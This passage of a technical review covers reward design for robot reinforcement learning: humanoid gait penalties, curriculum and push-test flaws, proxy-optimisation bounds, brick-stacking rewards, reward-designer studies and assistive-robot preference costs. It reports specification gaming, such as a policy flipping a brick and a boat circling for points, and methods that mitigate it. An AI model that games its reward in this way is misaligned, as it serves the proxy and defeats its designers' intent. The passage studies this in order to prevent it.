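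*On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control* (Engel and Babuška, 2014) compares rewards more directly. It trained a simulated one-joint arm to raise a weight to a set angle and hold it there, with 50 repeats per reward. The arm was off target by an average of 0.142 radians with squared errors and 0.045 with absolute errors. Engel and Babuška's explanation also involves time. Squaring makes the large error at the start of the movement dominate, so that roughly the first 10 of 100 time steps account for over 90% of the total penalty, and discounting shrinks later penalties. Using square roots, which gives the reward a sharper corner, made learning unstable and raised the average error to 0.249.

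Using the Gaussian kernel means assuming that people hardly mind small speed errors. That is reasonable for a robot crossing a room, but less so for one that should be standing still beside somebody.

### A joint that no term covered

The second failure began when Bora removed the penalty on twisting the waist for training on rough ground. Bora did this because the settings came from a robot that turns with its hips, whereas this humanoid has no hip joint for turning and needs its waist. Without the penalty, the waist turned to its 45° limit and stayed there for every time step.

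If no reward term includes a joint's angle, the angle affects the reward only through side effects, such as a slight change in balance. If turning further always raises the reward slightly, the joint turns until it reaches its mechanical limit. A penalty of μq², where q is the angle from centre in radians, gets steeper as the joint turns away from centre. It keeps the waist short of its 45° limit if the side effect adds less than 1.57μ points per radian, the slope of the penalty at that angle.

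The training statistics did not reveal the problem. The policy with the twisted waist earned a total reward of 27.4, against 25.7 for the corrected one, and it fell in 2.8% of episodes instead of 5.3%. The totals come from different reward functions, so comparing them means little, but the fall rates can be compared. The twisted robot may have been steadier, although one run of each policy is not enough to tell. If so, the reward worked for keeping the robot upright. But it did not capture that nobody wants a robot whose chest points 45° away from where it is walking, a fault anyone watching would have noticed at once.

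In the final version, an operator commands the waist angle, and the robot earns a reward for matching it. That reward is another Gaussian kernel with a flat peak. At a commanded angle of 34°, the robot kept its waist between 28° and 36°.

Bora concludes that every joint the policy controls needs a term in the reward. A reward can also fail to specify the gait as a whole. When van Marum and colleagues rewarded only speed and orientation, their robot hopped on both feet, which satisfied every command. They fixed this by adding a reward for having just one foot on the ground. Added terms can also penalise useful behaviour. For standing, they chose not to reward having both feet down, because that would penalise the step a robot takes to recover from a shove.

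### Failures outside the reward

Engineers also use computable proxies to decide how hard to make the training, how to test the result and which motion to teach. Bora argues that these proxies can fail in much the same way as a reward, and that engineers check them less.

One example is the curriculum, a schedule that makes a task harder whenever the policy passes a test. In this task, the policy had to lift one leg by following a reference motion, a sequence of joint angles that Bora wrote by hand. It passed if its tracking error, averaged over ten joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians. The average was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians, even though the hip that was supposed to lift the leg missed its target by 59°, or 1.03 radians. That miss added only 1.03 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.03 radians to the average, because it affected one joint in ten for about 30% of the motion. With the other joints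 on target, the hip could have missed by 8 radians, more than a full turn, and the policy would still have passed.

A second check, that the robot had not fallen, did not help either, because the robot kept both feet on the floor. The curriculum raised the difficulty seven times, about as often as its timer allowed, and never blocked an increase. Bora now looks at the largest error among the joints that should move, and requires the lifted foot to press on the ground with less than 1 newton. Bora also counts blocked increases. A count of zero is a reason to look at the robot, but it doesn't prove a fault, because the policy may just be learning quickly.

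The foot-height statistic was also wrong. It was 61% to 69% of its target during training, but when Bora switched off the random noise that training adds to the actions, the foot did not lift at all. The noise had been tipping the foot onto its toe while that foot carried about half the robot's weight.

The push test gave misleading results even without any optimisation. It restarted all the simulated robots together, waited a fixed time and pushed them. Since they walked in step, the push caught every robot at the same point in its stride. From one side, a push of 0.5 m/s knocked over 88% of them, while a push of 2.0 m/s knocked over only 50%. Adding more robots would have made these figures more precise without correcting the error. Bora then pushed each robot at a random moment within a one-second window, which is longer than a full stride. Falls while walking rose steadily with the strength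 of the push, from 3% at 0.5 m/s to 47% at 2.0 m/s, and the difference between pushes from the left and right disappeared.

Odd results like these can come from the controller rather than the test. Van Marum and colleagues pulled on a standing Digit robot with a weight on a rope, and in some sideways tests it survived a stronger pull but fell at a weaker one. Because the robot was standing, the timing of the pull relative to its stride could not explain this. After they retrained the controller with simulated pushes closer to the real ones, it passed every test, which suggests the original controller had a real weakness. But they stopped testing each condition at the first fall, so some of the falls at weaker pulls may have been bad luck.

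Synchronised restarts can also harm training itself. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Bharthulwar, Tao and Su, 2025) studies policies that update after every few steps of a long task. If all the simulated robots start together, each update uses data from one short slice of the task, and the policy forgets the other slices before it trains on them again. Starting the robots at different points made learning faster and the final policies better on simulated robotics tasks.

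The last failure was in the reference motion. A robot standing on one foot needs its centre of mass above that foot. Bora's leg-lift motion respected every joint limit but put the centre of mass 0.21 m to the side of the foot. No policy can follow such a motion without falling, so training settles on a feasible motion close to it, which here meant keeping both feet down. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration, but none got the foot off the ground.

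Tilting the supporting leg by 20° brought the centre of mass to within 0.02 m of where it had to be, but a policy that had to discover the tilt from the reward alone tilted the leg by only 1° to 3°. Bora then added the reference angles directly to the motor targets, so that the policy only had to correct them. Even with no corrections, the foot stayed clear of the ground for the whole motion. The earlier attempts had therefore failed for two reasons: the original motion was impossible, and the repaired one was too hard to find by trial and error.

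### Why optimisation separates a proxy from its target

Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy. This definition fits the waist well. If the base policy was trained with the waist penalty, its waist stays near the centre, so leaving out the waist term changes the reward very little and the correlation is high. Optimisation then moves the waist to angles that the base policy hardly ever used, where the missing term matters. Under their definition, this counts as reward hacking only if the true reward ends up below that of the base policy, which depends on how the true reward weighs a straight torso against falls.

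The drift fits this explanation less well, because slow drifting is ordinary behaviour for a humanoid and the reward was already too weak there to outweigh other incentives.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much a proxy can still guarantee. Let μ be the share of time that a policy spends in each combination of state and action, with later time counting for less, and let r be the correlation under the base policy. If both gains are measured from the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy, then

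true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

where χ² = Σ(μ_new²/μ_base) − 1 measures how far the new behaviour has moved from the old. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. With χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

Suppose the base policy has its waist at the limit 1% of the time and the new policy 99% of the time. Considering only whether the waist is at the limit, χ² is about 97, and the proxy would have to rise by 5.9 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement. The formula gives no guarantee for a policy that visits any state the base policy never visits.

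The remedy is therefore to subtract a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy during training. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate this penalty with a discriminator, much like the one that compared a robot's movements with a dog's. In their traffic problem, the best version closed 84% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, but in their epidemic problem it closed only 16%. The method needs a decent base policy, which an engineer has when refining a working gait but not when training from scratch.

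### Optimising against the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues treat the problem as one of robust optimisation, which means preparing for the worst case. Instead of trusting one proxy, they consider every reward function that has correlation r with it under the base policy. For each candidate policy, they work out which of these rewards would make it look worst, and they train the policy to do as well as possible on that one. The worst case has an exact formula, so the policy can maximise

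r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

This bound resembles the earlier one but subtracts the squared proxy gain from χ², because a policy has to change its behaviour somewhat to improve on the proxy. In the example with r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the guaranteed improvement rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

Protecting against the worst case sometimes lowered the true reward. In the traffic problem, the worst-case score improved from about −19,600 with the older penalty to −268, but the true reward fell from 16.9 to 12.7. In the epidemic problem, the robust policy did better on both, while the older method ended up slightly below the base policy. Someone also has to choose r, which nobody can measure without knowing the true reward.

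Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing, a chatbot and a small grid world about watering tomatoes, but not on robots. One variant looks suited to walking because it assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known terms with unknown weights. But its advantage shrank when the true reward contained a term that was absent from training, and a missing term caused the trouble with the waist.

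Staying close to a base policy has another drawback, because a large improvement can differ from the base policy as much as a hack does. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested the penalty from Laidlaw and colleagues in four small grid worlds. They checked whether any penalty strength would rank the truly best policy above both the safe starting policy and the hacking one. In one world no strength ever did, and in the other three the result depended on the run and on how they built the policies.

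Their alternative is to screen new experience before the policy learns from it. When a reward differs from what a learned model predicts, the program trains two temporary copies of the policy, one with the new experience and one without. It keeps the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other by the current standards. In tests on three simulated bodies, including the four-legged Ant, this prevented the policy from hacking faults the researchers had planted, such as a sensor that gave a false bonus for hard impacts. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

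The method needs some initial data without reward hacking, and it catches only behaviour that is already worse by its learned standards. It would probably have missed Bora's twisted waist, because the reward had no waist term and so gave the model no basis for scoring the twist as worse.

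## Hand-written rewards for grasping and stacking

A program can reward a walking robot at every time step by comparing its speed with the commanded speed. Stacking one brick on another has no such step-by-step measure, because the task is complete only when the bricks are together.

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) studied this task with a simulated arm that had six joints and a three-fingered gripper. The arm had 7.5 seconds, or 150 time steps, to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and fit it onto another. Reaching, grasping and stacking each require precision from many different starting positions. Both bricks move freely, so a badly placed finger can knock one away. The stages also depend on each other, because a grip that works for lifting the brick may be useless for stacking it, and the mistake has no consequences until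 seconds later.

### Sparse and shaped rewards

The simplest reward for this task is 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. This sparse reward needs little design and is close to what a person would say. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the researchers watched videos of trained policies and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's own scores at 0.78 on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, but at only 0.26 on a set of humanoid tasks. Only two people rated the videos, but the difference is plausible because it is easy to see whether a robot arm has opened a drawer.

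An untrained policy moves more or less at random. Suppose random movement grasps the brick in one attempt out of 100 and, after a grasp, stacks it one time in 1,000. The robot would succeed once in 100,000 attempts, or about once in nine days of continuous attempts. Until then every attempt scores zero, so the scores provide no basis for favoring one attempt over another. When Popov and colleagues trained on the sparse reward alone, the robot never learned to stack. The same kind of reward was enough for learning to lift a brick or to stack one already in the gripper, because random movement sometimes achieved those.

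Designers add rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. Kilinc, Hu and Montana (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation using Simulated Locomotion Demonstrations*, object that this limits the method to tasks somebody understands well enough to break down. To avoid writing the progress rewards by hand, they first train the object in a simulator to move to its goal by itself, as if it had a motor. The robot then earns reward for making the object move the same way.

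Shaping can also change which policy is best. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a boat-racing game in which the designers rewarded the boat for hitting green blocks along the course. The policy learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

### Shaping that keeps the best policy

There is a way to reward progress without this risk. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a potential Φ, a number that the designer assigns to every state to indicate how promising it is. The robot earns the change in potential at each step, on top of its ordinary reward r:

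r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over time, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the policy does not choose that state. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the potentials do not change which policy is best.

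Suppose the potential is 0.25 while the robot holds the brick and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. Picking up the brick gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.2475. Dropping it one step later gives a reward of −0.25, which is −0.2475 after discounting. A robot that repeatedly picks up and drops the brick therefore gets no net reward for doing so, and neither would a boat that kept returning to the same place.

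Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about how the task works, potential-based additions and rescaling are the only changes to the reward guaranteed not to make a worse policy look best. They also show how to build potentials from distances and from subgoals, and both methods would suit stacking.

The guarantee covers which policy is best, but training may still fail to find that policy. The cancellation also assumes that the task never ends. If an episode stops after 150 steps, nothing cancels the last potential, so a robot holding the brick at that moment keeps a bonus of 0.99¹⁵⁰ × 0.25, or about 0.06. Designers can remove this bonus by setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode.

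### The brick-stacking reward

Popov and colleagues did not use potentials. Their reward pays the robot at every time step for the stage it has reached:

| Stage | Reward per time step |
|---|---|
| Moving the fingertips towards the first brick | 0 to 0.125, rising as they get closer |
| Fingertips within a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Carrying the first brick towards the second | 0.25 to 0.5, rising as it gets closer |
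| Bricks stacked | 1 |

One experiment compared four versions of the reward, with ten training runs each. With only the stacking reward, the robot learned nothing. Adding a grasping reward taught it to grasp, but slowly. With a reaching reward as well, it learned to grasp much faster but still did not stack. The robot stacked the bricks only with the full set of reward terms, including two that vary smoothly with distance.

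Getting the reward terms right took several attempts. In one failed version, the robot learned a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. In another, it held on to the brick because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

That second incentive can be strong. With 50 steps left, a robot that keeps holding the brick earns 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 points, while a successful stack would earn close to 50. If a failed attempt earned nothing more, trying to stack would raise the robot's expected score only if it succeeded at least a quarter of the time. A robot hovering just above the second brick earns almost 0.5 per step under the full reward, so it would need to succeed nearly half the time. Stacking is still the best policy in theory, but a robot that rarely succeeds loses points by practising it.

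The best-known failure came from the grasping term, which assumed that the brick would be 3 cm above the table only if the arm was holding it. One version mistakenly measured that height from the brick's underside, so the robot learned to raise the underside by flipping the brick over instead of lifting it. *Specification gaming*, by Krakovna and colleagues, made the example famous but suggests that the reward grew with the height of the underside. A reply in the comments on the article's LessWrong version corrects this, explaining that the robot earned a fixed bonus once the underside was above 3 cm. A reader had asked why the robot did not place the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would have taken more work for the same bonus.

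In Pan and colleagues' terms, this reward uses the wrong concept, because it measures the height of one point instead of whether the brick is held. The two occur together in any normal grasp, so the mistake would be easy to miss when reading the code. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller description of a stacked brick would include two conditions, both obvious once somebody has seen the flip: the brick's top face is above its bottom face, and its bottom face lines up with the top of the other brick.

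Popov and colleagues also reduced the need for shaping by changing where the robot starts. They began each training episode at a random point along a successful attempt by an already trained controller, so the robot was sometimes only moments from success. With these starts, the sparse reward was enough for all ten runs to learn to stack within a million time steps, equivalent to under an hour on 16 robots. The shaped reward from ordinary starts took up to ten million steps. However, this method first requires a controller or human demonstrator that can already do the task.

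The trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 simulated trials from random starts. The simulator supplied the exact positions of both bricks, which a physical robot would need cameras or other sensors to estimate.

### How experts tune their rewards

This kind of trial and error is normal. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward this way. They then watched 30 people design rewards by trial and error. Most were graduate students, and seven were advanced undergraduates.

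The task was much simpler than stacking bricks. A simulated creature lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It becomes thirsty at random and cannot eat while thirsty. The goal is to minimize how many of its 200 time steps it spends hungry. The participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They received $40, plus $10 for finishing in the top ten.

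A sparse reward of 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise would have worked with every available algorithm, but 97% of participants shaped the reward. When the food and water were in opposite corners, the optimal policy under 53% of participants' final reward functions was wrong for the task.

This usually happened because people scored how good each situation was without considering how rewards add up. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. This ranks the situations almost sensibly, but the creature can collect 0.3 points at every step by staying at the water, so the best policy is to drink forever and never eat. Popov and colleagues' robot, which held the brick instead of stacking it, had a similar incentive. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards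 accumulate.

Booth and colleagues also tested whether people had tuned their rewards to one algorithm. For the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice was valid in at least the easier layouts, they retrained agents on every reward the participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22, a discarded reward did much better than the final one with at least one algorithm. During training with the DDQN algorithm, the creature stayed fed for 138,092 time steps under a reward that one person had abandoned, compared with 1,031 under the reward they submitted.

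The 68% may be somewhat too high as a measure of over-tuning. Participants tried about four rewards each, so there were often around nine comparisons between a discarded reward and the final one, and one large difference was enough to count as over-tuning. Larger computer experiments still support the general finding. Agents trained with one reward averaged about 139,000 well-fed time steps using the DDQN algorithm over 30 runs, but about 15,000 using A2C. The researchers also ranked 107 rewards by how well they worked with each of four algorithms, then compared the rankings using a statistic that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The rankings for PPO and A2C were the most similar, at 0.25, and the other five pairs were between −0.08 and 0.13.

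Changing the discount factor was just as disruptive. The rankings of 5,196 rewards at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07. A reward copied from another project may therefore fail because of a setting that seems unrelated to it. These results come from one grid world, and nobody has run the same study on a robot arm, where each trial takes far longer and designers can run fewer.

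Booth and colleagues recommend writing the reward twice, once to define the task and once to help the algorithm learn. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2026) builds this separation into training. The designer writes pass-fail tests that define success and numerical measures of progress. A program then compares attempts, mainly by which tests they pass, and fits a reward to the comparisons. The method matched or beat hand-written rewards on simulated control tasks, but the tasks did not include grasping or stacking.

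### Checking a reward against a few rankings

A designer normally finds out whether a reward is any good by training a policy with it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a check that needs no training. A person ranks some recorded attempts, the reward function scores the same attempts, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two orders agree:

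σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. The result, Kendall's tau-b, runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Booth and colleagues used the same statistic to compare algorithms.

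The paper's example is a self-driving car whose reward gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes the other 10% averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rather stay parked. The reward and these people agree on the other five of the six pairs that the four options form. Subtracting disagreements from agreements and dividing by the number of pairs gives σ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

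Potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient if the attempts in each pair start from the same situation and the task has no time limit, because it then shifts both returns by the same amount. A designer can therefore add progress rewards of this kind without making the reward look less faithful.

Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for the hungry-and-thirsty grid. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. They also found the work less demanding with the coefficient. However, a program produced the "expert" ranking of 12 attempts by counting well-fed time steps. The study shows that designers can use the coefficient, but not that it would be accurate if a person did the ranking.

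A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used human judgements and a harder task. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips from a simulated lunar lander. Eleven other practitioners saw 15 of those pairs and tuned the eight weights in the lander's reward. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. With only five or six people in each group, the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Tuning was still slow, averaging 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without. The researchers therefore also developed a version of the coefficient that a computer can maximise directly, which replaces the usual Bradley-Terry loss when fitting a reward to preference labels.

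The coefficient cannot fully replace human judgement, because someone has to supply the rankings. In the grid world, a well-chosen set of 12 attempts gave nearly the same results as 1,200, but a more complicated task seems to need more. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which concerns a realistic racing game, found that the coefficient predicted success reliably only once the set of preferences was large enough. The project's own training runs had collected at most 40, which was probably too few to help.

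The score also depends on which attempts are included. If the recordings had not included a flipped brick, the faulty grasping reward could have scored a perfect 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting attempts from policies partly trained on different rewards, which makes odd behaviour more likely to appear. Once the rankings exist, a designer can use them to check any number of new rewards without further human effort.

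### Correcting a hand-written reward with preference labels

Instead of only grading a hand-written reward, preference labels can repair it. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep the designer's reward r₀ and train a neural network to add a correction c:

r = r₀ + c(state, action, r₀)

The correction lies between −1 and 1 at each time step. The network learns it from human comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula, as in the method of Christiano and colleagues, but applies the formula to the combined reward. Suppose the hand-written reward gives a clip of a flipped brick a higher total than a clip of a proper grasp. If a person prefers the grasp, training lowers the correction for flipping and raises it for grasping until the grasp has the higher total. In principle, this could undo the mistake in the brick reward, provided somebody labels a clip in which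 the robot flips the brick.

The hand-written part can be very crude. For most of the Meta-World tasks, it was the negative distance from the gripper to the object plus the negative distance from the object to its goal. On two tasks, pressing a button and unlocking a door, policies trained on such hand-written rewards alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while policies trained with the correction reached 100%.

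The advantage was largest when labels were scarce or wrong. With 500 labels per training run instead of the standard 5,000, success with PEBBLE, a widely used method that learns the whole reward from labels, fell below 60%, while success with the corrected hand-written reward stayed at 85% or more. When 10% of the labels on the button task were wrong, learning from labels alone succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 99% when starting from the hand-written reward. With 15% of labels wrong, the success rates were 2% and 46%.

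Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the hand-written reward, r₀, so that it increased as the robot moved away from the object. The robot still reached 100%, because the network receives r₀ as an input and could learn that low values were good. This suggests that the method can tolerate a bad starting reward, but also that the starting reward hardly matters when there are plenty of labels.

A program that knew the true reward supplied the labels in all of these tests. The team also ran a test with five volunteers, who provided 400 comparisons per training run for a window-opening task. Training with the corrected reward was again faster than with PEBBLE. However, the volunteers saw each clip's total reward as a guide, so their choices were not fully independent of a computed score.

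The final tests used a physical Franka arm, with policies trained in simulation. For picking up a cube and carrying it to a target, the hand-written part of the reward depended only on how close the gripper was to the cube. After 600,000 simulated steps, the corrected reward gave 85% success on the real arm and PEBBLE gave 0%. For pushing the cube, the corrected reward gave 70% and PEBBLE gave 50%, and PEBBLE had nearly caught up by 800,000 steps.

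Those policies had used about 6,000 computer-generated labels by step 600,000. A person would take five to eight hours to provide that many, at the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed.

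## Written-down patient preferences in assistive robotics

Preference labels are harder to collect for a robot that feeds, washes or scratches people than for one that pushes a cube. A volunteer can easily compare clips of cube-pushing, but the best judge of an assistive robot is the person it is touching, who may be frail. Researchers therefore train these robots in simulation on a model of a patient's body. The model can't provide feedback, so they write a formula for what a patient would probably want.

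Most of the work described below builds on *Assistive Gym*, a simulator with six tasks: scratching an itch, washing an arm, giving a drink, feeding, pulling on the sleeve of a hospital gown, and lifting an arm back onto a bed. The simulated patient is a man or woman of average size with a tremor, weak joints or a limited range of movement. The robot, one of four commercial models, has 20 seconds to help and chooses an action ten times a second. Each policy trains with PPO on 50,000 attempts.

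### Seven costs and their weights

At every time step, the robot earns a task reward plus a preference reward. In the feeding task, the task reward goes up when the spoon gets closer to the mouth and when food, represented by small spheres, goes in. The preference reward subtracts points for things that a patient would dislike:

r_H = −(α₁ω₁C₁ + α₂ω₂C₂ + … + α₇ω₇C₇)

Each C is a cost with weight ω. The designers set each α to 1 if the corresponding cost is relevant to the task and to 0 if it is not. For example, the pressure of clothing on the body matters for dressing but not for drinking.

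| Cost | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | fast movement of the robot's hands | 0.25 |
| Force off target | pushing on the person anywhere except the target, such as the mouth when drinking | 0.01 |
| High force | more than 10 newtons (N) near the target | 0.05 |
| Spillage | food or water landing on the person | 1.0 |
| Fast delivery | food or water entering the mouth at high speed | 1.0 |
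| Clothing force | fabric pressing on the body | 0.01 |
| Pressure | high pressure from a large tool | 0.01 |

The weights are the same for every task, and they imply some odd trade-offs. The speed penalty adds the speeds of the left and right hands, and it counts a one-armed robot's only hand twice. If that hand moves at 0.2 m/s, the robot loses 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 points per time step, or one point per second. If the spillage penalty counts spheres, the robot also loses one point for each spilled sphere, the same as for one second of this movement. A two-armed robot that moves only one hand, at the same speed, loses half as much per second, although the patient sees the same movement.

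All seven costs are zero for a robot that never moves. Only the task reward encourages the robot to approach the patient, so the size of that reward relative to the costs determines how much discomfort the robot will cause to complete the task.

The arm-lifting task shows how hard this balance can be, as the best robot succeeded in 8% of attempts and all four had negative average rewards. The policies often lifted the arm with the thin edge of the tool, which concentrated the force on a narrow strip of skin. The reward correctly penalised this pressure, which a patient would hate, but the robots did not learn a gentler way to lift. *Assistive Gym* also limits the robots' motor strength to make high forces less likely, so some of the gentleness in its results may come from weak motors instead of the preference reward.

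In a second set of experiments, the simulated patient could also move, using a policy trained alongside the robot's on the same total reward. The best robot's success rate rose on all five tasks, by an average of 30.4 percentage points. For washing, it rose from 24% to 81%. Some of this improvement is realistic, since a patient who can turn an arm will often turn it to expose an itch. But the simulated patient's reward also had exactly the same weights as the robot's, and its policy was trained with that one robot throughout. Few real patients will have had comparable practice with their robot.

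### Where the numbers came from

*Assistive Gym* gives no source for the weights or for the 10 N limit. It cites earlier research for the general idea that people may prefer robots that avoid large forces and move slowly and interpretably. Its reward function penalizes fast movement but has no term for interpretability.

Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020), in *Assistive VR Gym*, attribute the 10 N limit to a 2018 study of robot-assisted dressing from the same laboratory. Even if 10 N is a sensible limit for a sleeve, it may not be right for a scratching tool, since the same force that exerts a pressure of 1 kilopascal when spread over a washcloth of 100 square centimetres exerts 100 kilopascals on a scratching tip of one square centimetre.

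Erickson and colleagues also tested trained policies with people. Eight able-bodied volunteers aged 19 to 24 wore a virtual reality headset and sat in a wheelchair or lay in a hospital bed while a simulated robot tried to scratch, wash or feed them, or give them a drink. After each attempt, they rated on a seven-point scale whether the robot had helped, whether its speed was appropriate, and whether they were comfortable and would feel safe with a real robot.

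Policies trained the same way as those in *Assistive Gym* did badly. The Jaco robot succeeded in 46% of attempts with simulated patients but only 16% with the volunteers. It sometimes moved behind the wheelchair instead of scratching the itch. The PR2 robot moved away from people it was supposed to wash. The volunteers gave the robots an average rating of 1.2 out of 7 for washing them successfully.

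The researchers traced the problem mainly to the simulated bodies. In training, all patients of the same sex were the same height, and none bent at the waist. The researchers varied torso height over a 20 cm range and tilted the waist joints by up to 10° either way, then retrained the policies with the same reward. Success rose from 16% to 37% for the Jaco and from 50% to 55% for the PR2, and the ratings for help, comfort and safety all improved significantly. The old and new policies performed about equally well on simulated patients, so testing only in simulation would not have revealed the difference.

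This suggests that a person's comfort depends partly on whether the robot can find their arm. It provides little evidence about the seven costs, because the study never varied them and a virtual spoon cannot apply force to a person. The volunteers also practised each task with one of the new policies beforehand, which may have helped those policies in the comparison.

The simulator's measure of success is also questionable. It counts a wash as successful if the robot wipes at least 30% of the markers spread over the arm, and neither robot ever reached that threshold with a volunteer, even with the new policies. Yet on average across all four tasks, the volunteers agreed that the new policies had helped them.

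### Patients with random preferences

A fixed set of weights describes only one patient, but a robot in a care home would meet dozens. *Assistax*, a simulator released in 2025 and revised in 2026, therefore draws each simulated patient's preferences at random. It runs on graphics hardware, and a typical training run takes about 20 minutes, compared with roughly eight hours in *Assistive Gym*, so it is practical to train hundreds of different simulated patients.

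Its preference reward depends mainly on a preferred range of speed and a preferred range of force. By default, the patient likes the robot's hand to move at 0.06 to 0.14 m/s and to press with 1.5 to 3.5 N. Within the range, the robot earns the full reward for that preference. Outside it, the share it earns is

exp(−(x − c)² / 2w²)

where x is the actual speed or force, c is the middle of the range and w is half its width. For the default force range, c is 2.5 N and w is 1 N. At 4.5 N, the robot therefore earns exp(−2), or about 14% of the force reward.

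The formula behaves strangely in several places:

- The reward drops abruptly at the edge of the range. At 3.5 N the robot earns everything, and at 3.51 N it earns 60%, though no patient could feel the difference.
- Pressing too lightly costs as much as pressing too hard, so 0.5 N also earns 14%.
- Very large forces hardly matter. The robot earns 0.2% of the force reward at 6 N and practically nothing at 60 N, so the preference reward barely distinguishes a firm push from one that could hurt somebody.
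- A robot that is not touching the patient earns only 4% of the force reward. For scratching this makes sense, but in the feeding task it encourages the robot to press on the person.

The reward also includes a term for efficient actions and a small penalty each time the robot starts a new contact of at least 0.1 N, which discourages repeated prodding. The positive terms share a fixed budget B. If the weights on speed, force and efficiency are w_s, w_f and w_a, the most that the robot can earn for speed is

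B × w_s / (w_s + w_f + w_a)

With weights of 2, 1 and 1, speed gets half the budget and the other two get a quarter each. Patients can therefore differ in which preference matters most to them, but a fixed budget gives every patient's preferences the same total weight relative to the task. This scheme cannot represent a patient who would rather keep the itch than let the robot touch them carelessly.

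*Assistax* puts the preference budget at 40% to 50% of the overall reward. Its maximum scores match that range for scratching and washing, where preferences make up 50% of the attainable total, but not for feeding, toothbrushing and arm lifting. For those three tasks, preferences make up about 29%, because the budget is 40% of the task reward instead of the total.

The researchers create a population of simulated patients by drawing 610 combinations of preferences (630 in the appendix). The lower limit of the preferred force varies from 1 to 2 N, and the upper limit can be as high as 5 N. Preferred speeds range from 0.03 to 0.20 m/s. The researchers also vary how well the patient can move the arm. Each simulated patient learns to move alongside a robot, which the researchers then discard, leaving 630 trained patients for each task.

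### Testing a robot on patients it has never met

In the main experiment, the researchers trained the robot with only the five patients in the population who put the most weight on speed, then tested it with the other 625. They made the test deliberately hard, since the five patients resembled one another and many of the 625 had quite different priorities.

The coordination gap is the difference between the robot's reward with familiar patients and its reward with unfamiliar ones. *Assistax* describes the gap as significant but shows it in learning curves rather than as a single figure. Almost all of it came from the preference reward. The robot could still do the task for an unfamiliar patient, but in a way that suited the five patients it had trained with. The gap shrank considerably when the robot trained with more patients, or when the researchers chose the training and test patients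 at random from the same population.

*Assistax* gives its agents seven numbers describing the patient's preferred ranges and weights, so the robot had information about what a new patient wanted. It more likely failed because it trained on five similar patients and had little need to learn how to use those numbers. Training on a wide range of weights, as designers do for policies that take the weights as an input, should help.

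It is less clear how much the smaller gap means for real patients. When training and test patients are sampled from the same distribution, the test shows only whether the robot can handle new combinations of familiar preferences. The sampled patients may not resemble people in a care home, whose preferences will also not come already expressed as seven numbers.

### When only the patient knows the preferences

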